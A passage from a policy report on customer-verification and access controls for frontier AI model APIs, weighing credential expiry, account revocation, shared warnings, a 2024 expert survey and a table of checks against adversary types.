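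Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If keys are replaced weekly and theft is equally likely at any moment, a stolen key works for three and a half days on average. From December 15, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys, even in its lowest tier. It recommends a method that has software prove its identity each time it needs a temporary credential. Setting up that method is routine for a large company, but it could take days for a volunteer or a hospital's only administrator.

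Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or revoke access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Bans on ordinary accounts have had little lasting effect because the Chinese laboratories and their resellers soon opened others. Identity checks could make bans more effective by making each new account expensive. In the earlier invented example, a state-backed group paid $200,000 for a convincing business and gained $10 million from access. If the AI company caught the group every three months and the group needed a new business each time, a year's access would cost $800,000, or 8% of the gain instead of 2%. That probably still wouldn't deter a state, but it might deter a criminal group with less to gain.

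Mistakenly banning an honest member hurts it more than mistakenly refusing it membership, because its staff may already depend on the model. A hospital, for example, could lose access in the middle of an attack. This strengthens the case for a mild first response, such as restricting only the suspicious kind of request.

If companies shared warnings, an adversary banned by one could not simply move to another. Sharing helped Anthropic trace the Chinese laboratories, but it also spreads mistakes. If roughly six in seven alarms are false, as in the earlier monitoring example, companies that shared alarms without reviewing them would harm about six honest users for each adversary they exposed. A researcher might lose access to every leading model at once and not know which company raised the first alarm. Companies can avoid most of this harm by sharing only confirmed cases, along with the evidence,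 but a fast-moving adversary may get what it wants before its case is confirmed.

### What experts thought in 2024

Before these programs existed, experts had a fairly low opinion of KYC checks for AI. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures, including KYC screening for access to models with very high misuse potential or for users who produce large amounts of output. More experts rated KYC screening infeasible than any other measure, though only 9% did, or about seven people. It scored relatively low on effectiveness and rarely made the experts' lists of the ten best measures to combine.

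More respondents agreed that measures dealing with conduct would reduce risk. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would do so, depending on the kind of risk, and between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would.

The survey is weak evidence against today's programs. It covered four kinds of risk, including bias and harm to democracy, and knowing who a customer is doesn't make a model less biased. A measure that works only against hacking or biological weapons would therefore look mediocre overall. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised, which favors any check that depends on careful reviewers. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and few respondents worked in industry.

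No comparable survey appears to have been published since the access programs opened. The most recent official advice, from the US security agencies in September 2026, focused on detecting suspicious patterns of use and sharing data about them, which fits what the experts preferred two years earlier.

### Checks and targets

The table compares the checks against four targets. The front-company column covers only companies that an adversary has set up or controls. "Inferred" marks an entry that has no direct evidence and is based only on what the check examines.

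| Check | Opportunistic adversary | Front company | Hidden loyalty | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo ID and selfie** | Stops many forgeries, but not someone using a genuine ID | Little, since a nominee can pass (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Little: criminals have taken over verified sessions at other services |
| **Company registration** | Some deterrence through cost (inferred) | Little: many sellers don't insist on certified ID | Nothing: a legitimate company bought Cobalt Strike for Conti | Nothing (inferred) |
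| **Ownership records** | Little (inferred) | Some, if the record is accurate (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
| **Confirmation with the issuer** | Strong against forged papers (inferred) | Exposed GAO's forged license in the one case where a seller tried it | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
| **Work records and references** | Some, mainly by testing skill (inferred) | Some, if the reviewer contacts clients (inferred) | Little: the known insiders had genuine careers | Nothing (inferred) |
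| **Interviews and visits** | Strong against the unprepared (inferred) | Visits, or the prospect of one, stopped GAO three times in four; dummy servers allegedly fooled inspectors | Little (inferred) | A question about purpose exposed a hacked police account |
| **Monitoring with retained data** | Caught many users of ordinary accounts | Caught MiniMax's shell company | Some, if the conduct looks unusual (inferred) | Caught some, though the owners' traffic helped hide the attacks |
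| **User limits** | Nothing (inferred) | Keep access from spreading (inferred) | Reduce the number of possible insiders (inferred) | Leave fewer accounts to steal (inferred) |
| **Short-lived credentials** | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Shorten the use of a stolen key (inferred) |
| **Revocation** | Ends access, but ordinary accounts are easy to replace | Brief effect on Chinese laboratories, which replaced banned accounts | Ends access once someone discovers the misuse (inferred) | Ends the thief's access, and the owner's until the company restores it (inferred) |
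| **Shared warnings** | Some (inferred) | Helped Anthropic trace the laboratories | Little before discovery (inferred) | Some (inferred) |
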